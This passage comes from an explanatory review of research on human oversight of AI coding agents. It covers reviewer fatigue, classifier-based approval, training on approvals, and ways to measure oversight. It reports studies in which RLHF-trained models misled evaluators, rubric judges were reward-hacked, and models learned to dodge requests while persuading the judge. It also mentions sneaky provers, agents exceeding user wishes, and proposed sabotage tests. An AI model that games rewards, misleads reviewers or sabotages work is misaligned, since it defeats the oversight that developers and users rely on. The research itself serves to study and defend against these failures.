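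Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a model that blocks actions it classifies as too risky. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers refused 6, or about 5%. If they had reviewed only those 116, they would have raised the overall catch rate by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. People guarding a real database might do better, and Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The earlier post says auto mode is arguably worse for someone who carefully reviews every action. In Anthropic's tests on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier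 missed 17%.

Developers who review an AI agent's code carefully don't reliably review its actions with the same care. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully read all or nearly all of the agent's code, 61% frequently let at least one kind of action through without looking at it closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference too small to mean much. For example, a developer who reads every line of a change to a shop's checkout code may still approve a command that deletes customer records without looking at it closely, and the deletion wouldn't show up in the code.

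Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Of those who reported being aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which may affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many requests they approve. The data are volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, so they can't show what caused the gap.

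Half of the respondents agreed that agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Agents had left them with less typing but more of the work that tires reviewers. They found it hardest to understand code they had not written, keep track of changes across files and sessions, and deal with not knowing whether the output was right.

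### Learning less while finishing the task

If skill at programming helps people catch silent defects, it matters whether they still acquire that skill when an AI system does the programming. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library that lets a program handle several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

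The group with the assistant averaged about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer most needs. They think this is because people without the assistant had to resolve more errors themselves. The typical participant in that group encountered three errors, compared with one in the AI group. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

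Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors, taking 22 minutes and scoring 65%. Two had it generate the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they scored 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the higher scores may reflect more capable or curious programmers asking better questions.

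The trial measured how much people learned about something new in about an hour. It did not measure whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have, which was Bainbridge's concern. The evidence on that question is mostly self-reported. One of the twelve AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI.

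### The argument that oversight erodes itself

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, combine these concerns into one argument. People have to supervise agents as they work because agents can do damage in ways nobody could list in advance. Supervising them takes expertise, sustained attention and an up-to-date understanding of what the agent is doing. But people who delegate their work to agents get less practice at it, routine approvals wear down their attention, and an agent's logs are too long and fast-moving to follow. Mitchell et al. write that "oversight degrades the overseer" and conclude that developers should give the needs of human overseers as much priority as the abilities of the agents. They also warn that approvals from tired people may end up as training data.

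Researchers have found that people miss many silent defects while feeling confident, that testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and that programmers learned less about a new library when an assistant helped them. The claim that supervising agents for months makes a capable reviewer worse at reviewing is an inference from these findings and from older studies of automation. Testing it would require measuring the same reviewers repeatedly over a long period and comparing them with similar people who did not use agents.

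Some of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is also indirect, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays. Those findings don't measure how well people review code. Reviewing can also be practice. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* got better at recognising defects over a single session, although they had feedback that most reviewers don't get. Supervision probably does erode skill if it consists of clicking "approve", but it may preserve some if it requires reading and testing.

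Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan an agent is already carrying out, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up.

Data on how people use Claude Code gives the objection some support. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without individual approvals about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned to save their attention for moments when something looks wrong. That would make sense for visible problems but wouldn't help with silent ones,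 and the figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed developers over time and found that some became less cautious while others spent more and more time checking.

Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better tools, such as clearer explanations and logs, will solve the problem. But they argue that explanations can be wrong, that people seldom study them closely, and that no interface cures the fatigue of a long session. Kaufman and Murali's results support their points about explanations. Auto mode fits their argument less well, because there a tool did far better than the people it replaced. It may make more sense to relieve people of reviewing clearly dangerous commands than to help them do it. That would still leave faults that a classifier can't recognise, such as breaking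 a payment rule that the developer never wrote down.

The last objection is that well-aligned systems will need little oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, that existing rules require human oversight now, and that training on human preferences assumes people can recognise good work. Better alignment would probably reduce some risks, but an agent with good intentions could still make honest mistakes or follow hidden instructions planted by an attacker, which are two of the four causes of dangerous actions listed in Anthropic's engineering post.

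### Remedies for the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures, most of them borrowed from research on other kinds of automation. Few have been tested with people who supervise coding agents.

One suggestion is that reviewers record their own view before they see the system's recommendation, which should also limit anchoring on a critique. This has some experimental support. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported that designs that make people think before accepting AI advice can reduce overreliance. However, users may like such designs less, and forming an opinion about six changed files takes longer than giving one on a single decision.

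A more limited option is for a developer to write down the case most likely to break the code before opening the summary. For the checkout page, that might be a payment that times out and goes through again. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people most often failed because they never tested a risk specific to the task. One participant succeeded after noticing that the supplied example didn't cover differences in capitalization. Writing down a case first is aimed at the failure to test such risks, but the study didn't assign anyone to do it.

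The case for forced pauses is weaker. People who caught silent defects took longer, but a timer can't make someone spend the time thinking. Permission requests already force a pause, and the testers still approved most of the dangerous commands. A pause may work better if it is rare and comes with a specific question, such as which assumption the approval depends on.

Breaks and rotation, in which people take turns or alternate between kinds of work, are meant to deal with fatigue, but results from Anthropic's testers suggest a limit to how much they can help. If a break fully restored a tired reviewer's attention, they would go from catching about 5% of the dangerous commands to about 17%, and would still miss five out of six. Rotation also requires a new reviewer to learn what is going on, as Bainbridge's operators did when they arrived early. Rotation seems more useful for long monitoring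 shifts than for reviewing a change that takes an afternoon to understand.

Regular practice without AI has the clearest rationale. Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who worked without AI learned more, especially about debugging. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the more skilled programmers caught more defects. Neither study shows that an hour of unassisted work a week would help an experienced reviewer catch more defects, or how much practice would be enough. Reviewers should probably practice on the code they review, since solving unrelated puzzles won't teach them how the shop handles a repeated payment.

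Telling reviewers which errors they missed is also worth trying, because participants improved so much after seeing their results. Reviewers of real code seldom learn what they missed unless a customer complains, so a team may have to plant errors to give them that feedback.

The need for practice and feedback grows as agents improve. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems might require the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A developer whose agent gets the payment code right for a year will have had little practice at finding a bug that charges customers twice.

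## What happens when approvals train the model

If the company that makes the coding agent collects approvals for training, each approval both lets a change through and serves as evidence of what a good change looks like. The model writes outputs, a person or a model judge approves some of them, and the training procedure turns the approvals into rewards. The model then produces more of whatever was rewarded, which may be correct code or may be summaries that leave out awkward details.

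Mitchell and colleagues describe how tired reviewers could make this worse. A tired reviewer might approve a vague plan because it reads well, when an alert one might have held it back. If developers count that approval as a success, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken the next review further. They propose this loop as a risk and have not measured it. Developers could cause it unintentionally by rewarding approval when they want correct work.

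### Quality, ratings and the learned stand-in

True quality is whether the output does what it should, such as charging each customer once. The evaluator's rating is what a person or judge concludes in the time available. A learned stand-in, usually a reward model, predicts that rating. Training directly raises the stand-in's score. It raises the rating only if the stand-in predicts ratings well, and true quality only if evaluators can recognise it.

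Suppose a model answers 100 questions. The evaluator approves 90% of the right answers, 70% of the well-argued wrong answers, and 20% of the poorly argued wrong answers. Training improves the model's arguments but teaches it no new facts.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers, poorly argued | 24 | 4 |
| Wrong answers, well argued | 16 | 36 |
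| Answers approved | 70 | 80 |
| Wrong answers approved | 16 | 26 |

Approvals rise from 70 to 80 while quality stays at 60. A reward model trained on these approvals would show the same apparent improvement. Approval also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct, since the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 23% to nearly 33%.

A slight preference can be enough to start this, because some training methods compare outputs only with each other. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a method in which the model writes eight responses to a prompt. Each response's reward is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If seven responses score 6 and the eighth scores 6.1, the eighth gets the same reward as if it had scored 9. Real scores vary for many other reasons,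 which weakens the effect, but a preference that recurs across thousands of prompts keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

Sharma and colleagues analyzed Anthropic's preference data and found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs (cited in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

### An experiment on misleading people

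In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF would make small models more convincing without making them more correct. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a task-specific reward model that imitated people who had judged arguments about these stories. The other used a general reward model trained on the public's comparisons of chatbots' replies on the website Chatbot Arena. The researchers had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This imitated the evaluators, who had written two or three simple tests per program in a pilot.

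People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each answer and could consult the story. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The false positive rate in the last column is the share of wrong outputs people accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

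| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. In the first, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to about 35%. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, since the students spent slightly longer on programs written after training and ran slightly more tests on them.

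The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and argued consistently for one answer, while the untrained models sometimes switched answers partway through. The trained models' programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

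### The bugs and the corrected rerun

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to build on this result. When the researchers reran the original code with the general reward, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Looking for the cause, they found that the software cut each story to about 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to answer the question.

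The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. They therefore usually couldn't identify the right answer or reward it. Training could still make the argument sound better. In the programming task, the software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

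Chandna and colleagues corrected the general-reward setup by giving the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. As the reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

They then restored the bugs, which cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model, but kept the newer model and the reasoning. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the full story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the bugs can't be the whole explanation for the original decline, although Chandna and colleagues say at one point that they are. The older model or the lack of reasoning may have contributed, but the reviewers did not test these separately.

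Wen and colleagues told the reviewers that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check long texts either. They also said that the judges in Khan's debate experiments hadn't seen the story. The reviewers replied that those judges had other help, such as verified quotations they could trust, and that the paper never mentions the restriction.

People did accept more wrong outputs from the trained models in all three setups, and the rerun, which had no human evaluators, does not contradict that. But the experiments don't show that standard RLHF causes this in general, because no sensible developer would train a model on stories it can't read. The effect sizes are also a poor guide to what happens at a company.

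The objection affects each setup differently. For general-reward questions, the corrected experiment suggests the opposite about correctness. That weakens later arguments that rely on the original figures, such as the one in *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that cites them as evidence of a "performance illusion". The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% comes from the task-specific setup, which Chandna and colleagues did not rerun. Its reward model also lacked the story, so the same objection applies, but no experiment has tested a corrected version. The objection weakens the programming result less, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and a reward for passing two simple tests could plausibly produce code that passes simple tests and little else.

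The flawed setup resembles what happens when a developer approves a change after reading only the summary. The developer sees an argument for the change but not the code, just as the reward model saw an argument but not the story. Unlike the model in the experiment, though, the coding agent can read the code, so it can also earn approval by being right.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions, which they distinguish from paid annotators' ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. Rewarding users' approval would be expected to produce flattery, although flattery can have other causes.

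*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On one benchmark, four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

### When a model gives the reward

A model can provide the approvals instead of a person. Constitutional AI did this for harmlessness in 2022. In 2024, researchers at Meta went further with self-rewarding language models, using the same model to write responses and judge them. The model wrote several responses, scored them, and was trained to prefer the ones it had scored higher. The updated model then repeated the process, so each round of scoring shaped the responses in the next.

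Where nobody can check an output directly, human or AI feedback is still the predominant way to train, according to Liu and colleagues. Many researchers now have the judge apply a rubric written for each prompt. The reward is

(sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights).

For a medical question, a rubric might give 5 points for the right dose, 3 for naming a dangerous interaction with another drug, and 2 for advising when to see a doctor. An answer with only the dose and the advice would score 0.7. If the judge also gave the 3 interaction points for the vague remark that "some drugs interact", the score would rise to 1, and the model would learn that the vague remark is enough.

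*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers trained a small model on medical and science questions with rewards from a single judge. Every 25 training steps, three stronger judges from different companies graded the same answers. The researchers then calculated how often all three rejected a criterion that the training judge had just begun to credit.

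When the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the more accurate gpt-oss-120B as judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met half of a two-part criterion, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. The problem didn't show in the weaker judge's own scores, which kept rising to the end of training. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

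A more accurate judge could not make up for gaps in the rubric. After training with gpt-oss-120B, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most criteria gave points for including something, so an extra claim could earn points, and a false claim lost no points if no criterion mentioned it. The judges without rubrics were also models, so their preference isn't a direct measure of quality either. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a related pattern in which some parts of the rubric score fell systematically as the total rose.

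A developer can watch for this by having a second judge grade the same answers during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another model family, and tracks how much the training judge overrates the model. But Liu and colleagues found a case where the stronger judge was fooled too.

In one experiment, researchers treated gpt-oss-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then used these judges to train other models. When the judges scored outputs without reasoning beforehand, the models earned higher and higher rewards while gpt-oss-120B rated them lower and lower. When the judges reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss-120B's ratings rose too, which looked like success. But reading some of the outputs was enough to reveal that the models had learned to avoid the user's request and persuade the judge that this deserved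 a high score. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for a public benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above much stronger models.

### Judges that prefer machine prose

Even without being tricked, judges can steer training badly if they prefer the wrong kind of writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section from published research papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol write a replacement of similar length. Both models then compared the replacement with the original, in both orders. They preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. With a standard rubric written by a model, the machine-written section scored higher every time.

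The rubrics may explain why the judges so rarely chose the published section, though it isn't necessarily the better one. The rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, and gave credit for each one that appeared, so a model that put the whole paper into its introduction did well, and an expert who had left details for later sections lost points.

Li and colleagues reversed the result by changing how the rubrics were made. One model followed a set of instructions to write a rubric for each section, and a judge used the rubric to score the expert's text and a model's. Another model then used the cases where the expert's text had scored lower to revise the instructions. The revisions were meant to raise the expert's score relative to the model's by rewarding real quality, not superficial signs of authorship. After five rounds, the average gap on papers not used in this process went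 from 4.2 points in the model's favour to about 2.8 in the expert's. The new rubrics rewarded selection and economy more than coverage.

The reversal alone doesn't show that the new rubrics measure quality, since the procedure keeps whatever makes experts win. Experts led GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points for well-written papers and only 0.37 for poorly written ones, which is somewhat reassuring. The researchers also used the rubrics to train a 27-billion-parameter model. In a blind test on their own papers, they preferred its sections to the untrained version's 16 times out of 18. The test was small, the judges had an interest in the method, and it didn't compare the model with expert writers.

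Even these rubrics were vulnerable once a model trained on them. After one round of training, the model scored 11.0 on the first set of rubrics, on a scale where the expert's text scores 10. But its score on a new set, designed to find its remaining faults, fell from 10.4 to 7.0. A second round of training that included the new set brought that score back to 10.4. Rubrics therefore seem to need replacing as the model learns to satisfy them.

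Training may cause the judges' preferences by making a model's writing more predictable and also teaching the model to prefer predictable writing when judging. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* on two families of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Every copy wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories written by the other family.

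The trained copies' stories became more predictable. They were 7% to 9% less surprising per word or word piece in one family and 24% to 25% less in the other, as measured by a model from the opposite family. But the judges' preference for the more predictable story in a pair grew by less than one percentage point in the best estimates, and probably by no more than about five even for the pairs that differed most. Training instead made the judges' choices depend more on the stories' length and order. When asked which story was "more creative", one trained judge chose a scrambled version over the original 87% of the time.

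The second study doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' result. Its stories were all machine-written, so it didn't test how judges compare machine prose with human prose, and its judges were far smaller than Opus 4.8. It does make one explanation less likely, at least for small models. The sensitivity to length fits both studies, since Li and colleagues found in early trials that models without a length limit wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals and tended to score higher for it. A judge's preferences also don't have to change during training to do harm, because a constant preference for long or crowded text is enough to train a model to write it.

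### Training for outputs that others can check

Developers can also reward outputs for being easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why this might be necessary. A model trained to solve school mathematics problems, and rewarded only for correct final answers, became very accurate, but its written solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

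In the remedy, a model called the prover writes solutions, and a much smaller one called the verifier judges them.

1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns most for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns most for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

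The sneaky solutions expose the verifier to the mistakes it is likely to miss, so it gradually becomes harder to fool. A convincing wrong answer earns a reward in ordinary RLHF, but here the helpful prover gets none for it, because the training procedure checks its answers against the correct ones.

Over several rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. People became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study may have been flawed. They also tested the verifiers by training a prover only to convince them. Until the fourth round, this prover could win high scores from verifiers about a thousandth of its size while getting fewer than one problem in five right.

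When the verifier was as large as the prover, it unexpectedly did not become more robust, and the solutions remained hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, although they can't rule out poor settings as the cause. If they are right, a copy of the coding agent would be a poor choice of verifier for this kind of training.

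Training a model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. The model trained for both correctness and checkability got about 60% of problems right, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss by splitting the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other, the translator, rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it. The solver got 57.0% of problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both.

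Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people find the translated solutions easier to check. They also note that their single model may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof. The translator's reward depends on reaching the same final answer as the solver, so its text may justify that answer with different reasoning from the solver's. Readers can still use such text to check the answer, but not to learn how the solver works.

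Both methods need training problems with known answers, which limits their use where oversight is hardest. For code, developers could create such problems by planting bugs, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT, and reward an agent for explanations that help a weaker model tell sound changes from faulty ones. No one has tested whether that would help a person find a double-charging bug spread across six files, since the people in Kirchner's study checked school mathematics.

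## Measuring the quality of oversight

A team that wants to know whether its reviewers catch faults usually starts with numbers it already has, such as how often they approve a change. If p is the share of changes that are faulty, h the reviewers' hit rate and f their false alarm rate, the share they approve is

1 − [ph + (1 − p)f].

The team sees only each reviewer's approval rate, which depends on three unknowns: the share of changes that are faulty, how often the reviewer rejects faulty changes, and how often the reviewer rejects sound ones. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and two reviewers each approve 95%. One may have rejected exactly the faulty changes, while the other rejected changes at random and caught only one fault in twenty.

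An override rate, the share of the AI system's verdicts that a person rejects, is just as ambiguous. If it falls, the system may have improved or the person may have stopped checking. The rate of agreement with the system is no better, because someone who copies its verdicts always agrees with it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes how a failing process can stay hidden. Overloaded reviewers keep approving work and reporting the same throughput, so the institution seems from outside to work as before, but they approve some of the work in batches and judge some by the submitter's reputation.

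Langer and colleagues suggest measuring whether overseers detect and override wrong outputs. This requires a team to know which outputs were wrong and to count the correct outputs that overseers flagged by mistake.

### Ability to tell and willingness to flag

Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring an AI system as a task of this kind. In the theory, each change leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty changes arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Two measures follow from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

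d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the reviewer's average suspicion of faulty work and of sound work. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell faulty work from sound. The second, c, is the position of the reviewer's threshold for flagging work. It is 0 halfway between the two averages and rises as the reviewer becomes more reluctant to flag.

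A hypothetical reviewer judges 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty, first without an AI review and then with one that reports "no problems found".

| | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 4% |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.00 |
| c | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Faulty changes missed | 10 | 20 |
| Sound changes flagged | 95 | 38 |
| Correct verdicts | 895 | 942 |

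The reviewer can still tell faulty changes from sound ones almost as well as before, but now needs to be much more suspicious before objecting, and so misses twice as many faults. Overall accuracy still rises from 89.5% to 94.2%, because sound changes are much more common and the reviewer wrongly objects to fewer of them. A team that tracked only accuracy would think the message had helped.

A large fall in d′ would have meant that the reviewer could no longer tell faulty outputs from sound ones, which calls for more time, better information, training or a test that exposes the fault. If c rises, the team could instead hide the AI's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own, or make it easier to object. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Dropping such a target might lower c without further training.

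Some extra reluctance is reasonable, though, if the AI review really does remove faults. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard rule for the best threshold. If only mistakes carry a cost, the reviewer should flag a change when the evidence favours a fault by more than

(sound changes ÷ faulty changes) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

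When the bell curves have equal width, the best c is ln(r × k) / d′, where r is the ratio of sound to faulty work and k is the cost of a needless investigation divided by the cost of a missed fault. In an earlier example, a check cut the faulty share from 10% to 2.3%, which raised r from 9 to about 43. If missing a double charge costs 50 times as much as a needless investigation, the best c rises from −0.81 to −0.08. The reviewer was right to become more reluctant to flag work after the message, but the reviewer's c of 0.75 is far too high for payment code.

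AI overseers can shift in the opposite direction, rejecting more when an assistant claims to have checked its work. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues had five language models accept or reject an assistant's recommendations, such as a restaurant that had to be cheap and have good food and service. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and the overseers could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The overseers wrongly rejected 39% of sound recommendations when the assistant claimed no checking and 60% when it claimed to have verified each requirement. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Bias (c) went from −0.94 to −1.58, while sensitivity (d′) rose slightly from 2.42 to 2.68.

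The models had become more likely to judge a recommendation faulty, probably because a longer account gave them more claims to confirm. In about 60% of the false alarms, the stated reason was that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews cut false alarms by 21 to 32 points in the three most affected models. Two Claude models changed much less than the other three, so switching overseers might also help. The figures for d′ are less reliable than those for false alarms, because the rise in d′ depends on about four verdicts. The overseers missed about 4 of 285 faulty recommendations with no claims of checking, and none with the longest account. The experiment also included no hidden faults, which an account of careful checking might well help to conceal.

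A reviewer can give a degree of certainty instead of a yes or no. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026), people rated pairs of faces on a scale from −3 (certain they were different people) to 3 (certain they were the same person). The researchers could then calculate hit and false alarm rates at six possible thresholds from one set of answers. How well people spotted false matches depended on the algorithm that produced them. Likewise, a code reviewer's d′ applies to the faults that a particular agent makes and a particular set of checks misses, so a team should measure it again when the agent or the checks change.

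### Planting known faults

Seeded errors are faults that a team plants on purpose, so it knows which outputs are wrong. OpenAI used planted bugs to train CriticGPT, and a team can use them to test its own reviewers. For the checkout page, it might work like this:

1. Take a change that the team has good reason to think is sound, and add a fault like one that has reached customers before. For example, remove the order number from a repeated payment request.
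2. Confirm in the payment provider's test system that the customer now pays twice.
3. Run the usual tests and AI review. Discard the fault if they catch it, because reviewers normally see only work that has passed.
4. Put the change in the ordinary queue, with a block that prevents it from merging whatever the reviewer decides.
5. Record the verdict, then tell the reviewer what the fault was.

The queue should also include correct changes that look odd. Peh and colleagues point out that if a test counts only the errors people catch, someone who flags everything gets full marks. The test they are developing, which measures how well people work with AI, includes true but surprising statements alongside the errors.

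They also found that a model may refuse to plant an error. When they told one to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which revealed the attempt. They now use ordinary code to insert errors after the model has replied.

A usable estimate of a reviewer's catch rate takes more planted errors than a team might expect. If a reviewer catches 80% of them, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points with 20 errors, 8 points with 100, and 5 points with 250. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, the team needs about 80 planted errors before the change and 80 after it. At one a day, each set would take 16 working weeks. Pooling results from several reviewers is quicker but can hide one who misses nearly everything.

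The margin of error for d′ is wider still, at about 0.4 either way with 50 seeded faults and 500 sound changes. That is too wide to distinguish the invented reviewer's 2.12 from 2.00, but the rise in c from 0.22 to 0.75 would show clearly. In a small sample, a reviewer may also catch every fault, which makes the z-score of the hit rate infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faults, so 10 out of 10 counts as 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

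Planting more faults doesn't show whether planted faults resemble natural ones. Someone planting a fault has to think of it first, and will probably change a line or two. A natural fault may come from a mistaken belief that the reviewer shares, such as a wrong assumption about a payment provider that affects six files. Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted faults and also find 12 natural ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, there were 15 natural faults and 3 remain. If reviewers catch natural faults only half as often, there were 30 and 18 remain.

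Teams can narrow this gap by reusing real faults, for example by undoing an old fix and resubmitting the original mistake. But reviewers may remember the mistake, and teams can reuse only faults that someone eventually found. People can also inflate the results by planting easy faults or telling colleagues which changes are tests.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes experiments to test oversight against deliberate sabotage. A company would instruct an AI system to undermine the company's research, such as by inserting a backdoor, and count how many attempts its oversight catches. It would have to run the experiments in an isolated copy of its systems, which makes them less realistic. The experiments also wouldn't show whether a model would attempt sabotage without instructions.

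### Non-experts supervise, experts grade

In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts supervise a model and experts grade the result. This tests a whole method of supervision, including how people question the model and decide when to trust it, whereas seeded errors test one person's verdicts on finished work. In the full design, the non-experts stop when they are convinced that the model does the task reliably, and the experts then compare the result with what the model does under expert supervision. The aim is to find methods that would work on the first attempt, with no expert to report the mistakes.

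The detailed results of the first trial, by Bowman and colleagues, show how to read such an experiment.

| | Exam questions | Questions about a long story |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Estimated expert level | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model closed about two-fifths of the gap between the model's performance alone and that of experts. This fraction is more informative than the improvement alone because it also shows how much of the gap remains. It is only approximate, since the expert score on the exam questions was a guess at how a committee of specialists would do.

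The trial also measured whether people knew when they were right. Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers into a vote weighted by confidence. When the vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 81% of exam questions and 88% of story questions. Participants sometimes believed a false claim because it sounded plausible and they knew too little to check it. In real oversight, nobody would send these confident errors to an expert.

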